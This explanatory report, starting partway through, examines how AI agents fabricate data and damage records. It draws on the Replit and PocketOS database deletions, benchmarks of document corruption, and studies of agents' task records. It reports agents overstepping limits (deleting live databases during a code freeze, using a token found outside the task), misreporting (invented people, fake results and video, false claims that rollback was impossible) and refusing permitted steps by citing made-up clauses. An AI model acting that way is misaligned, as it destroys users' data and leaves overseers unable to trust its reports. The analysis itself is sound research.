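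The fallback also lets a script pass its test when it should fail because it can't reach its database. An agent that treats its own script running to the end as proof of success may then tell the owner in good faith that the connection works.

### Results without a real experiment

Research agents write code, run experiments and report the results. When a dataset requires a login or a training run exceeds its time limit, an agent can substitute made-up results in two ways. It can type numbers into the results table, which can't be traced to any program or log. Or it can generate a dataset, run the planned analysis on it and report the output. A reviewer who reruns the code will then get the same numbers and may take that as confirmation.

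Suppose the shop's owner asks whether customers with a discount code spend more, and the agent can't reach her orders. It generates 1,000 orders instead, half of them with a code, using this rule:

order value = €120 + €30 × *d* + random noise

Here *d* is 1 for an order with a code and 0 for one without. If the noise has a standard deviation of €50, the measured difference between the groups will be close to €30, with a standard error of 2 × 50/√1,000, or about €3.16. The 95% confidence interval will run from roughly €24 to €36. The calculation is correct and the result looks convincing, but the €30 comes from the agent's own rule. If the agent generated 100,000 orders, the interval would shrink to about €0.62 on either side, but the owner would learn nothing about her customers.

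Simulating data is a normal research method when the report discloses it. Statisticians do it to check whether a method can recover a known effect. In the example, the agent presents a test of the method as a finding about the shop.

*MLR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 201 open-ended research tasks drawn from machine-learning workshops, reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in 80% of cases. That figure covers more than made-up data, because a bug can make an experiment invalid even if the agent used the right data and accurately reported what it saw. The figure also describes agents from 2025, and OpenAI's own tests suggest that misleading reports on coding tasks have become less common since then.

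Agents can also fabricate evidence that a program has a fault. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a video made by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that appeared to show a feature working before a code change and failing after it. When Luu tried both versions by hand, the bug didn't appear as shown. Codex had recorded the video in an artificial browser environment built to imitate the failure. This is one user's anecdote, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that visual evidence from an agent, like a table, needs to be checked to see whether it came from the real system.

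### Replit and the 4,000 fictional people

The best-known case of made-up records involves Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent ("vibe coding"). In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, used Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. He posted about the project as he worked.

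Gil reports in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day, the agent had invented people, produced fake reports and begun overwriting real entries with fake ones. It had also written a parallel, fake algorithm that made the app appear to work.

Then the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to make no further changes. The app used the same database for development and live data, so a command issued during development could destroy real records. In messages to Lemkin, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared to be empty.

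Lemkin also said in a LinkedIn video that the agent had created about 4,000 fictional people. Reports disagree about how those records relate to the deletion. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) puts the deletion first and describes the fake user data as an attempt to hide it. Lemkin's own posts, as news outlets quoted them, give a different order:

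| Date in July 2025 | What Lemkin posted |
|---|---|
| 17 | The agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports |
| 18 | The agent had deleted the entire database during a freeze |
| 19 | Rollback had worked, although the agent had called it impossible |
| 20 | The agent had broken another freeze |

The date of the first post comes from TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) implies the post appeared a day later, but also places it before the news of the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* gives the same order, with complaints about fake data on day 8 and the discovery of the deletion on day 9. The agent was therefore making up data before Lemkin knew his database was gone, and he said at the time that it did so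 to hide bugs.

It is less clear when the agent made up the 4,000 people. In the video, quoted in The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025), Lemkin said that he had been vibe coding for 80 hours "last week" and that the agent had lied to him all weekend. TechTarget counts 13 July as day 4 of the project, so he had too little time to work 80 hours before that weekend ended. He therefore probably recorded the video after the weekend of 19 and 20 July, when he already knew about the deletion. But the agent could have made the records he described at any point in the project. There is no claim in the quoted posts that it created them to hide the deletion.

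The story that fake data was used to cover up the deletion may have come from readers combining two of Lemkin's complaints. He wrote on 17 July that fake data was hiding bugs, and on 18 July that the agent "hid and lied about" the deletion.

The agent's clearest false statement after the deletion was about recovery. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version and that rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, didn't cover databases. But Replit's quick-start guide, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, said that a rollback also reversed database changes. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while Fast Company, quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Both may be describing his use of Replit's rollback function.

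Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable in a post on 20 July. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, as quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The company also began automatically separating development databases from live ones, said it would improve backups and rollback, and started work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation and that a fix was on its way.

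Separate databases would have prevented this deletion, and better documentation might have prevented the false statement about rollback. Neither would stop an agent from inventing people. Separation would keep the invented records out of the live database during development, but a developer could still test an app against them and believe that it worked. SaaStr also doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

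Masad confirmed the deletion, but the claim about 4,000 fictional people rests on Lemkin's account, and the agent's messages come from screenshots he chose to post. It is unclear what his eleven warnings in capital letters were about. The Economic Times quotes him saying he told the agent eleven times not to do it, in a passage about both fake users and code changes, while SaaStr connects the warnings to changes during the freeze. He did say that he never asked for what the agent did, which is all the definition of a synthetic substitute requires.

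### The argument that the agent deceived its user

Lemkin described the agent's behaviour as lying. Stated in full, the argument for calling it deception runs:

1. The agent had evidence that the data was unreal.
2. The agent presented the data as real.
3. The agent did so in order to mislead the user.
4. Therefore, the agent deceived the user.

The conclusion follows if deception means knowingly presenting something false in order to mislead. Each premise needs its own evidence, and the cases above support some better than others.

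**Evidence that the data was unreal.** A complete record of what entered the model's context can show what evidence the model had. In the New York dialogue, the context held no flight records and no search had run, so nothing in it supported UA123. This shows that the model had evidence the flight was made up, but not that it used that evidence. Better signs that it did would be written reasoning that describes the flights as examples, or correct answers when someone asks, in copies of the same conversation, whether a search had taken place.

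Generated datasets can leave clearer evidence of fabrication. If an agent writes a program that combines random first names and surnames into 4,000 people, the program is evidence that the people are made up, and it sits in the agent's own working record. A variable called `mock_users` would be even stronger evidence. The news reports about Replit don't say how the agent made its fictional people, so it is plausible but unproven that it wrote such a program.

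The false statement about rollback is different, because the argument requires the agent to have had evidence against what it said. If the agent had no access to the documentation, it may have had no such evidence. It still had no good basis for claiming that recovery was impossible, so the statement was at best a reckless bluff. Fortune reports that Lemkin considered two possibilities, that the agent had made up its answer or that it didn't know about the recovery options.

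**Presentation as real.** This premise is the easiest to check because it concerns the output. "I found 2 award flights" presents invented flights as search results, though the model could have used the format's summary field to explain that no results had arrived. Checking the premise for the fictional people in Lemkin's database would require knowing what the agent told him about them and whether anything in the records marked them as samples. His post about fake data hiding bugs suggests that nothing did, but it is a user's summary, not the messages themselves.

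The evidence is weakest for the claim that the agent aimed to mislead. The user's false belief was a result of the behaviour, but the argument needs it to be the reason for the behaviour. The agent's confessions don't settle this. Gil reports that it described itself as "lazy and deceptive", and Lemkin says in The Economic Times that it admitted lying on purpose. But a language model produces a confession in the same way as any other text, and an angry accusation makes one likely. The agent had also wrongly told Lemkin that his data was beyond recovery, and its statements about its own motives deserve no more trust than that one.

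The model's behaviour under changed conditions would be better evidence of whether it aims to mislead. A researcher could repeat the failed search in two versions, with the search log visible to the user in one and hidden in the other. If the model invented flights mainly when the log was hidden, that would support an aim to mislead. The test would need care, because mentioning the log might reduce invention simply by indicating that the search hadn't run. Steps that serve only to conceal, such as deleting the program that generated the records or changing their dates to look authentic, would also be evidence of intent.

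Luu's video comes closest of these cases to meeting this premise. Building an artificial browser takes many steps, and the imitation seems to have no purpose except to look real. But the agent might have built a mock-up because the task called for a video and it couldn't operate the real browser. Its log could show whether it tried the real environment first and whether it ever described the mock-up as a mock-up.

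### Completing a pattern under pressure to deliver

The rival explanation doesn't assume any intent to mislead. The earlier point about likely continuations also applies to whole tables. A request for flights under 30,000 points is likely to be followed by a list of them, whether or not the context contains any. Torsten Volk, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, explained the Replit case in a similar way, saying that the model predicts what sounds right without knowing what it doesn't know.

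The invented flights fit this account well. Flight numbers such as UA123 and DL789 look like examples from a manual, the prices are round, and the five flights are spread across five major airlines. Someone trying to fool an experienced traveller would probably choose less obvious details. The flights to Rome are more believable, and the prices in both dialogues stay within the user's limits, but these plausible details don't favour either account, since a model that completes patterns well will also produce them.

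A small pilot by Hoang gives the rival account some direct support. When a session began with an example of a finished answer ("Found 40 award options", followed by a table), the model responded to the next filter request with a made-up count and never called the filter tool. In one probe it reduced 40 options to 10. None of the five runs with a stronger instruction against this used real data. When the session began with an example of a tool call instead, all five runs used real data, with or without the stronger instruction.

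The pilot covered one model on one route, and Hoang doesn't treat it as a controlled experiment. But the contrast is what pattern completion predicts, because the model continued in the form the example set. If the model had been trying to mislead, it would have had no obvious reason to stop after seeing a tool call. The prompt examples that taught the direct design to answer without searching had a similar effect.

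The pressure to produce a result can come from the output format, the user or training. Hoang's format called for a list of flights, and in the earlier experiments on failed tools, false claims of success were far more common when users forced a choice. Training could add to this pressure if graders rewarded finished work and couldn't tell real data from invented data. A model might then learn to produce convincing substitutes because they had earned rewards, without aiming to mislead anyone in a particular conversation. Some people would call that deception too, because the behaviour persists by fooling the people who judge it. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it is then a claim about the agent's training rather than its aim, and the evidence would have to come from the training process.

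Which account is correct affects what a developer should try. If the form of the context causes the behaviour, changing the examples, permitting an empty answer and making sure the search runs should reduce it. If the model aims to mislead, those changes may only lead it to invent data where nobody is checking. The user needs protection in either case, because invented flights are useless to a traveller.

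## Gradual damage to documents and stored notes that agents edit

An agent can also damage real records while making an edit the user asked for. When the shop's owner tells it to correct order 1004 from €150 to €145, the agent might do so but also change order 1009 from €175 to €157. The second change counts as overwriting because her request covered only order 1004.

### How one edit damages the rest of a file

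The risk depends on how the agent writes the change. In a database, it can send a command that names a single cell:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET amount_paid = 145 WHERE order_id = 1004;
```

The model writes only the new value, so it can't miscopy the other nine rows. An agent editing a text file may instead read the whole file and write out a complete new version. It then has to copy everything it should leave unchanged, and any copying error becomes part of the file. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a similar design in software that drafts scientific papers, in which the model rewrites an entire section, such as the results, in each round of revision. The alternative is to replace only a numbered range of lines.

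Once an error is in the file, later edits can build on it. Suppose the owner next asks for a column showing a 10% sales commission. The agent calculates 10% of €157 and enters €15.70 for order 1009, when the commission should be €17.50. The two wrong figures are consistent with each other, so the new column makes the wrong amount look right. Comparing the file before and after this second edit wouldn't reveal the original error, because both versions contain the €157. She would need the version from before the first edit.

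### Measuring damage with reversible edits

Testing for gradual damage directly would require a correct version of the document to compare against after every edit. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoid this requirement by using pairs of edits that undo each other. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. It has 2,125 editing tasks across 310 work environments, each built around a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens.

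One document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The first instruction tells the model to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the second tells it to merge them back into one in date order. A model that made no mistakes would return the original ledger. Other tasks for the ledger include converting the amounts to euros and changing the accounting format.

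Each instruction goes to the model in a new session with only the current files, so the model can't look back at the original. If *s* is the original document, σ the first edit and σ⁻¹ its reverse, one round trip produces *ŝ*₁ = σ⁻¹(σ(*s*)). That result becomes the input for the next round trip, usually with a different pair of edits. After *k* edits, or *n* = *k*/2 round trips, the reconstruction score is:

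RS@*k*(*s*) = sim(*s*, *ŝ*ₙ)

The function sim compares the meaning of two documents and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means they are equivalent. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program to calculate the score for each domain. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't change the score, but changing the amount to 800 g lowers it sharply.

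A 25% loss means that the score fell by a quarter, but the share of text lost may be different. When the researchers calibrated the programs, a document missing 10% of its blocks could score 90% or less.

A model could also get a perfect score by returning the file unchanged. To check for this, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify 12,409 edits, and it labeled 93.8% of them as full or partial attempts at the task. Partial attempts made up 16.7% of all edits. They are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may slightly overstate the models' performance.

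### Results after 20 edits

In the main test, 19 models each made ten round trips (20 edits) per environment. They had no tools and wrote out the modified files directly. Their context also contained 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, related documents that the task doesn't require. For the Hack Club ledger, these included the organisation's reimbursement policy.

All 19 models lost content. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a final score of 80.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 73.1% and GPT-5.4 with 71.5%. GPT-5 Nano did worst, with 10.0%. The top three lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%.

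Python code survived best, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 domains.

Scores also depended on the type of document and the complexity of the task. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, science and engineering files scored 97.3% on average, compared with 89.9% for everyday documents such as calendars. Scores fell from 94.0% for tasks with one type of operation, such as sorting, to 82.6% for tasks that combined five.

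Models did slightly better on documents with more repeated phrases, although repetition caused errors in the copying experiments. In a real ledger, repeated phrases surround distinct dates and amounts, which may help a model track its position in the text.

A short test can give a misleading ranking. After one round trip, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level, at 91.5% and 91.1%. After ten, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%.

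### Do the errors compound?

Laban and colleagues say that errors compound over long interactions. If this means that each round trip removes the same share of what remains, the first round trip should predict the rest. With a score of *r* after one round trip, the score after ten would be *r*¹⁰. The measured scores were higher:

| Model | After one round trip | After ten, at a constant rate | After ten, measured |
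|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 31% | 49.5% |

The same is true of the other 14 models. GPT-5.4's losses slowed from 5.7 points in the first round trip to 0.6 in the tenth, but they continued to accumulate. In a longer test, its score fell from 72.9% after 20 edits to 58.7% after 100.

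The slowdown is partly due to repetition. Each environment has about seven editing tasks on average, so many sequences repeat tasks before the tenth round trip, and repeated tasks do less damage. GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% when it performed the same pair of edits ten times, compared with 66.9% when the pairs varied. But its losses were already shrinking over the first four round trips of the main test (5.7, 5.0, 3.9 and 3.4 points), before tasks began to repeat.

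The damage is also very uneven. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip. These failures account for about 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss and an even larger share for every other model. In GPT-5.4's case, 13.9% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip. If every run faced the same risk each time, the share with at least one after ten round trips would be:

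1 − (1 − 0.139)¹⁰ ≈ 78%

The actual share was 55.2%. One likely reason is that some documents are much more fragile than others. The fragile ones fail early and pull the average down quickly, while the sturdier ones lose less later. Repeated tasks would also reduce the number of later failures.

Few individual files therefore score close to the 71.5% average. Critical failures lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 26 points per run on average, or roughly 48 points for each run that had any. The other 45% of runs had only smaller losses. A user who checks the first few results and finds them accurate may still lose a large part of the document in a later edit.

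Losses were greater in larger files. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000, although each figure is based on only five documents. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. That is less than the 7 points that would have resulted if each round trip had added the same 0.7, although Laban and colleagues describe the effect as snowballing.

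Removing the distractors raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one round trip, but by 6.3 points after ten. Across the four models in this comparison, the gain after ten round trips ranged from 2.8 to 8.4 points. An agent that loads irrelevant files may therefore do more damage over a long project than a single edit would suggest.

### Missing content and altered content

To separate deletion from corruption, Laban and colleagues counted items such as ledger entries or ingredients before and after editing. If the original has *N* items and the final version has *M*, then:

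coverage = min(*M*/*N*, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

For example, if a ledger shrinks from 100 entries to 90 and scores 70%, deletion accounts for 10 points of the loss and corruption for 20. Across the 38 domains where counting items was meaningful, deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano but 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models mostly keep the right number of items but get some of the contents wrong.

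The count can misclassify a loss as corruption if a model drops one entry and duplicates another, because the total stays the same. A separate classification of individual failures found a smaller difference between models, with deletion making up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o. By either method, checking the number of rows would miss most of the stronger models' errors, as it would miss the shop's €157.

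### How far the test resembles real work

Few people would split a ledger by category and merge it again, let alone make ten similar round trips in a row. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by the same researchers, describes the benchmark as a stress test and says it doesn't measure task success or user outcomes.

However, reversing the edits mainly serves to measure errors, and a single edit can still do harm. If the forward and reverse edits in GPT-5.4's first round trip did equal damage, each preserved about 97.1% (the square root of 94.3%). An error of about 2.9% could matter a great deal in a ledger.

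The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. Laban and colleagues excluded edits that a short program could complete easily, and most of their tasks reorganise or transform a document, so the results don't show how much damage an agent would do when correcting a single amount. In other ways, the test was easier than real work, because the documents were short and the instructions left nothing for the model to guess.

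Another objection is that the main test gave the models no tools, so they had to write out whole files. The researchers therefore gave four models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python. All four scored lower with the tools, by about 6 points on average after 20 edits. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT-4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%. The tools should have helped in one way, since the models could choose not to open the distractors.

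But this setup had no tool for changing part of a file. The writing tool replaced the whole file, so a model could make a targeted change only by writing a Python program. GPT-5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of tasks and on writing files directly for 49%, compared with 10% and 75% for GPT-4.1. The experiment shows that tools don't help much when a model still rewrites files, but it doesn't show that targeted editing fails.

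Microsoft also says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the follow-up gives no measurements from such systems. In *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, Danjou recommends the automatic checks that programmers already run on code. Those checks are most developed for software, where the benchmark found the least damage. In a ledger, a check on formatting would not catch a wrong amount.

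Current models may do considerably better, since the newest tested model with a dated version, GPT-5.4, came out in March 2026. GPT-4o, from November 2024, scored only 14.7%, which suggests rapid progress but doesn't show how well models newer than those tested would score.

### Ordinary edits to office files

Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested finished products on more typical requests. Their benchmark, OfficeEditBench, has 170 tasks involving spreadsheets, presentations and documents. In one, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 MWh, but the approved figure is 20,075,477. The agent has to correct the workbook, a chart in the slides and the conclusions that depend on the figure. It must not change the raw records or the figures for other states or months.

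An output passes only if it contains every required change and leaves all protected content as it was. Wu and Wu report these results for three AI products as of September 2026:

| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one file, local change | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium: business edits, some with linked files | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Hard: three files per task | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

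The agents returned readable files in 145 of the 150 hard cases, but none of those files contained all the requested changes. All of them would have failed even with no damage elsewhere, so the zeros don't mean that the agents ruined every file. Damage was also common. Text that should have stayed the same failed its check in 128 of the 145 cases, and protected spreadsheet content failed in 112. Some of these checks may be too strict, because they can reject harmless differences in wording or format, and no independent reviewer has judged the outputs.

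The clearest evidence of overwriting comes from outputs that contained every requested change but still failed. In the easy tasks, Codex made all 50 requested changes, but 8 of its spreadsheets failed because a hidden worksheet had become visible. In the medium tasks, 8 of WorkBuddy's 45 outputs with complete changes still failed for some other reason, as did 5 of Codex's 49. Wu and Wu caution against ranking the products by these figures because the products may have had different numbers of attempts and different resources.

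Some damage has no visible effect at first. In one task, WorkBuddy produced the correct values but, according to the person who ran the test, replaced an AVERAGE formula with a fixed number. Suppose the shop's spreadsheet uses a formula to calculate its average order, €148.70, and an agent replaces the formula with that number. The owner sees no difference. When she later corrects order 1004 to €145, the average should become €148.20, but the cell still shows €148.70. She may blame her correction for the error, although the agent's edit caused it.

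An agent can also damage a file by changing too little. WorkBuddy updated one document so that a delay of 15 minutes or more counted as late, but it left a flight with a 15-minute delay labelled as on time. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested whether systems that change a fact in a scientific manuscript also correct the statements that depend on it. Even the best system missed roughly 30% of the hardest of these corrections. An agent has to work out which parts of a file depend on an edit, update them, and leave the rest alone.

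### Wrong task records that agents treat as fact

Agents also keep notes for their own use, such as a list of completed steps. An agent may rely on these notes long after the events they describe, when it can no longer check what happened. A wrong entry then has the same effect as a wrong amount in the shop's table.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, studied this in simulated purchasing projects. In each episode, a user gave the agent a plan, then over 44 turns asked for steps out of order, cancelled one step and changed some dependencies. The user sometimes asked again about a finished step, and the agent had to recognise that it shouldn't repeat the work.

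In the strictest version, a separate program recorded whether each step was still to be done, blocked, done or cancelled. On each turn it told the agent what followed from the record, and it rejected any action that the record ruled out. An episode succeeded only if the agent carried out every requested step that was due, did each one only once, and did nothing else.

With an accurate record, or nearly so, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 98% of episodes with 15 steps. The researchers then corrupted the record at random by marking unfinished steps as done, marking finished steps as unfinished, or removing dependencies. They ran 64 episodes at each rate of corruption. The last column shows what would happen if each error independently had a 40% chance of ruining the episode, a value chosen here to fit the data:

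| Average errors added per episode | Success, measured | Success, if each error had a 40% chance of causing failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.84 | 72% | 70% |
| 1.95 | 41% | 45% |
| 6.45 | 6% | 7% |

The estimate for an average of *m* errors is 0.98 × e^(−0.4*m*), assuming that the number of errors varies randomly between episodes. Unlike the document scores, these results fit a constant rate of damage, partly because the scoring rule fails a whole episode for one wrong step.

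The type of error made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues replayed the saved episodes from the two lowest rates of corruption to find those with only one error. Marking an unfinished step as done ruined all 12 episodes in which it was the only error. Marking a finished step as unfinished ruined 7 of 14, and removing a dependency ruined none of 16.

Falsely marking a step "done" is so harmful because nothing appears to go wrong. When the user asks for the step, the program reports it as already complete, and the agent repeats this without doing the work. If the record of the shop's bills had this error, the agent would tell the owner that it had paid a supplier when it hadn't.

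The program kept a separate log of the actions it had accepted, which the corruption didn't affect. Zhang and colleagues calculated that rebuilding the list of completed steps from this log would have restored the correct decision at 409 of the 417 points where corruption had changed it. They used saved episodes and didn't run the agent again, so the effect on the final success rate is unknown.

The runs without random corruption give some idea of how often a model makes such errors itself, because a language model created the record from the plan and updated it after the user's changes. The record differed from the true plan in 226 of 1,280 episodes (18%). Qwen3-235B recorded every cancellation correctly but fully updated the affected dependencies in only 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the size of the plan.

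Most of these natural errors did no harm, and success in the uncorrupted runs stayed between 93% and 99%. One reason is that the program marked a step as done only when it had evidence that the step had happened, so the model's claims alone could not create the most dangerous kind of error. An agent that updates its own list without such a check lacks this protection.

### Correct records that agents ignore

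The program in the corruption test turned its record into instructions and blocked actions that conflicted with it. When an agent only reads a record, it may not follow it. Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-235B with an accurate checklist but no instructions or blocking. The table shows success without written reasoning on each turn:

| What the agent had | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
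| The conversation only | 38% | 50% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 59% |
| Notes it wrote itself | 70% | 79% |
| Instructions based on the record | 84% | 87% |
| Instructions and blocking | 98% | 98% |

In one episode, the agent wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed" and carried it out again. When the agent reasoned on each turn, its success rate with the checklist rose to 80% for 10 steps and 88% for 15, so part of the problem was that it had not thought through what the record implied.

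Surprisingly, unverified notes worked better than an accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state of a task influences an agent more strongly than reading it. When the agent kept its own notes, it still repeated finished steps 21 to 27 times per 128 episodes. We can't tell from the success rates whether it wrote incorrect notes or ignored correct ones.

These results also limit how far the corruption test applies to ordinary notes. An agent that often ignores a correct checklist might ignore a wrong one too, so a false entry could do less harm in ordinary notes than in a system that enforces the checklist. That harm would probably grow as agents became better at following their notes.

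Agents sometimes cite records that don't exist. In the uncorrupted runs with reasoning, Qwen3-235B refused 12 steps that the program had instructed it to carry out. In nine of those refusals, the model cited a clause it had invented, which said that the project had been terminated.

The conversation can also become a false record. In one set of runs with the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the program refused 86 actions, but 70 of the agent's replies still implied that the work was complete. The program reported each refusal only on the next turn, after the agent had written its reply. When the program reported refusals within the same turn, none of the 89 affected replies implied that the work was complete. If an agent later summarised one of the misleading conversations in its notes, it could record a step as done when it had never happened.

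## Deletion and alteration of live databases

An owner can often restore a damaged file from an earlier copy. A live database is harder to restore because it changes all day, so even last night's backup lacks today's orders. An agent can also empty every table in a database with a single command.

Whether such a change counts as overwriting depends on what the user authorised, not on what the agent has access to. If an owner gives an agent her database password so that it can correct order 1004, the agent can also delete all ten orders, but she hasn't agreed to that. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) calls unauthorised changes made during ordinary work collateral damage. To test for it, researchers have to specify which records and fields the agent may change, whether it may notify anyone, and whether the request extends to related records in other tools. The boundary also depends on what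 the database contains. For example, "Cancel Murphy's order" is unclear if the shop has two customers called Murphy.

Most of the documented cases began as repairs. Suppose the shop keeps a test copy of its orders table, and the owner asks an agent to fix a login problem there. The agent could destroy the live orders in several ways:

- Wrong target: it empties what it takes to be the test copy, but the connection details lead to the live table.
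- Wrong belief about scope: it deletes the storage that holds the test copy, unaware that the live table is stored there too.
- Disregarded instruction: the owner has told it to delete nothing without asking, and it deletes the table anyway.

A single incident can involve more than one of these.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its live database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

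The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this account about 30 hours later:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which is a unit of storage.
3. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
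4. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion request. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.
5. The volume's backups were stored on the same volume and went with it. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, meaning one that held live data. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the route the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

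The two accounts differ on whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane says that they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token has full power. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project and, optionally, a single environment. Crane therefore seems to be wrong about environments and projects. He may be right about operations, because the only option that Abdelwahab says has more detailed permissions is a login method for third-party apps. Both agree that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make clear how much access the token gave.

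News reports also disagree about the task. Jacobs writes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure. Java Companion, in *How Claude Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds*, describes a request for a database migration (a change to a database's structure). Crane doesn't mention a migration and says the task was in staging. Abdelwahab doesn't identify the task, but he confirms that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it was trying to fix something unrelated.

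### What PocketOS recovered

On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Because the backup was old, newer clients had no accounts in the restored database but were still being billed through Stripe, a payment service.

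Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway says the recovery was complete.

Some reports still describe a permanent loss. Techzine writes that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the most recent months, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident tracker, lists "significant data loss". Those descriptions fit the situation on the Saturday, but they are probably out of date, because Crane and Railway, who had opposing interests in the dispute, both later reported a recovery. Neither has published a count of the recovered records or explained how PocketOS combined them with any changes clients made to the old copy in the meantime.

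It is also unclear what happened to the backups. According to Railway documentation quoted by Crane, wiping a volume deletes all backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. He doesn't say which copy the company used.

The agent may have chosen the wrong target by sending the production volume's identifier by mistake, or it may have misjudged the command's scope if staging and production shared one volume. The published facts don't show which happened, and Crane's post doesn't include the logs that would. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

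### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Many headlines presented this reply as an explanation, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers that some details came from the chatbot itself.

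The claims in the reply need different kinds of evidence. A log can show which command the agent sent and whether it opened Railway's documentation first, and the project's settings can show which rules it had. The claim that it guessed is as doubtful as the Replit agent's confessions, because it concerns what led to the command and the model wrote it afterwards, when asked to explain the deletion. By then, the model's context probably included the command, the rules and the news that the live data was gone, which is enough for a convincing story about a careless guess.

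The agent confessed to breaking a rule that didn't apply, which suggests that it was fitting its answer to the accusation. The rule it quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a tool that programmers use to store versions of their code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The instruction never to guess is more relevant, but the agent broke it only if it guessed, which is the claim in question.

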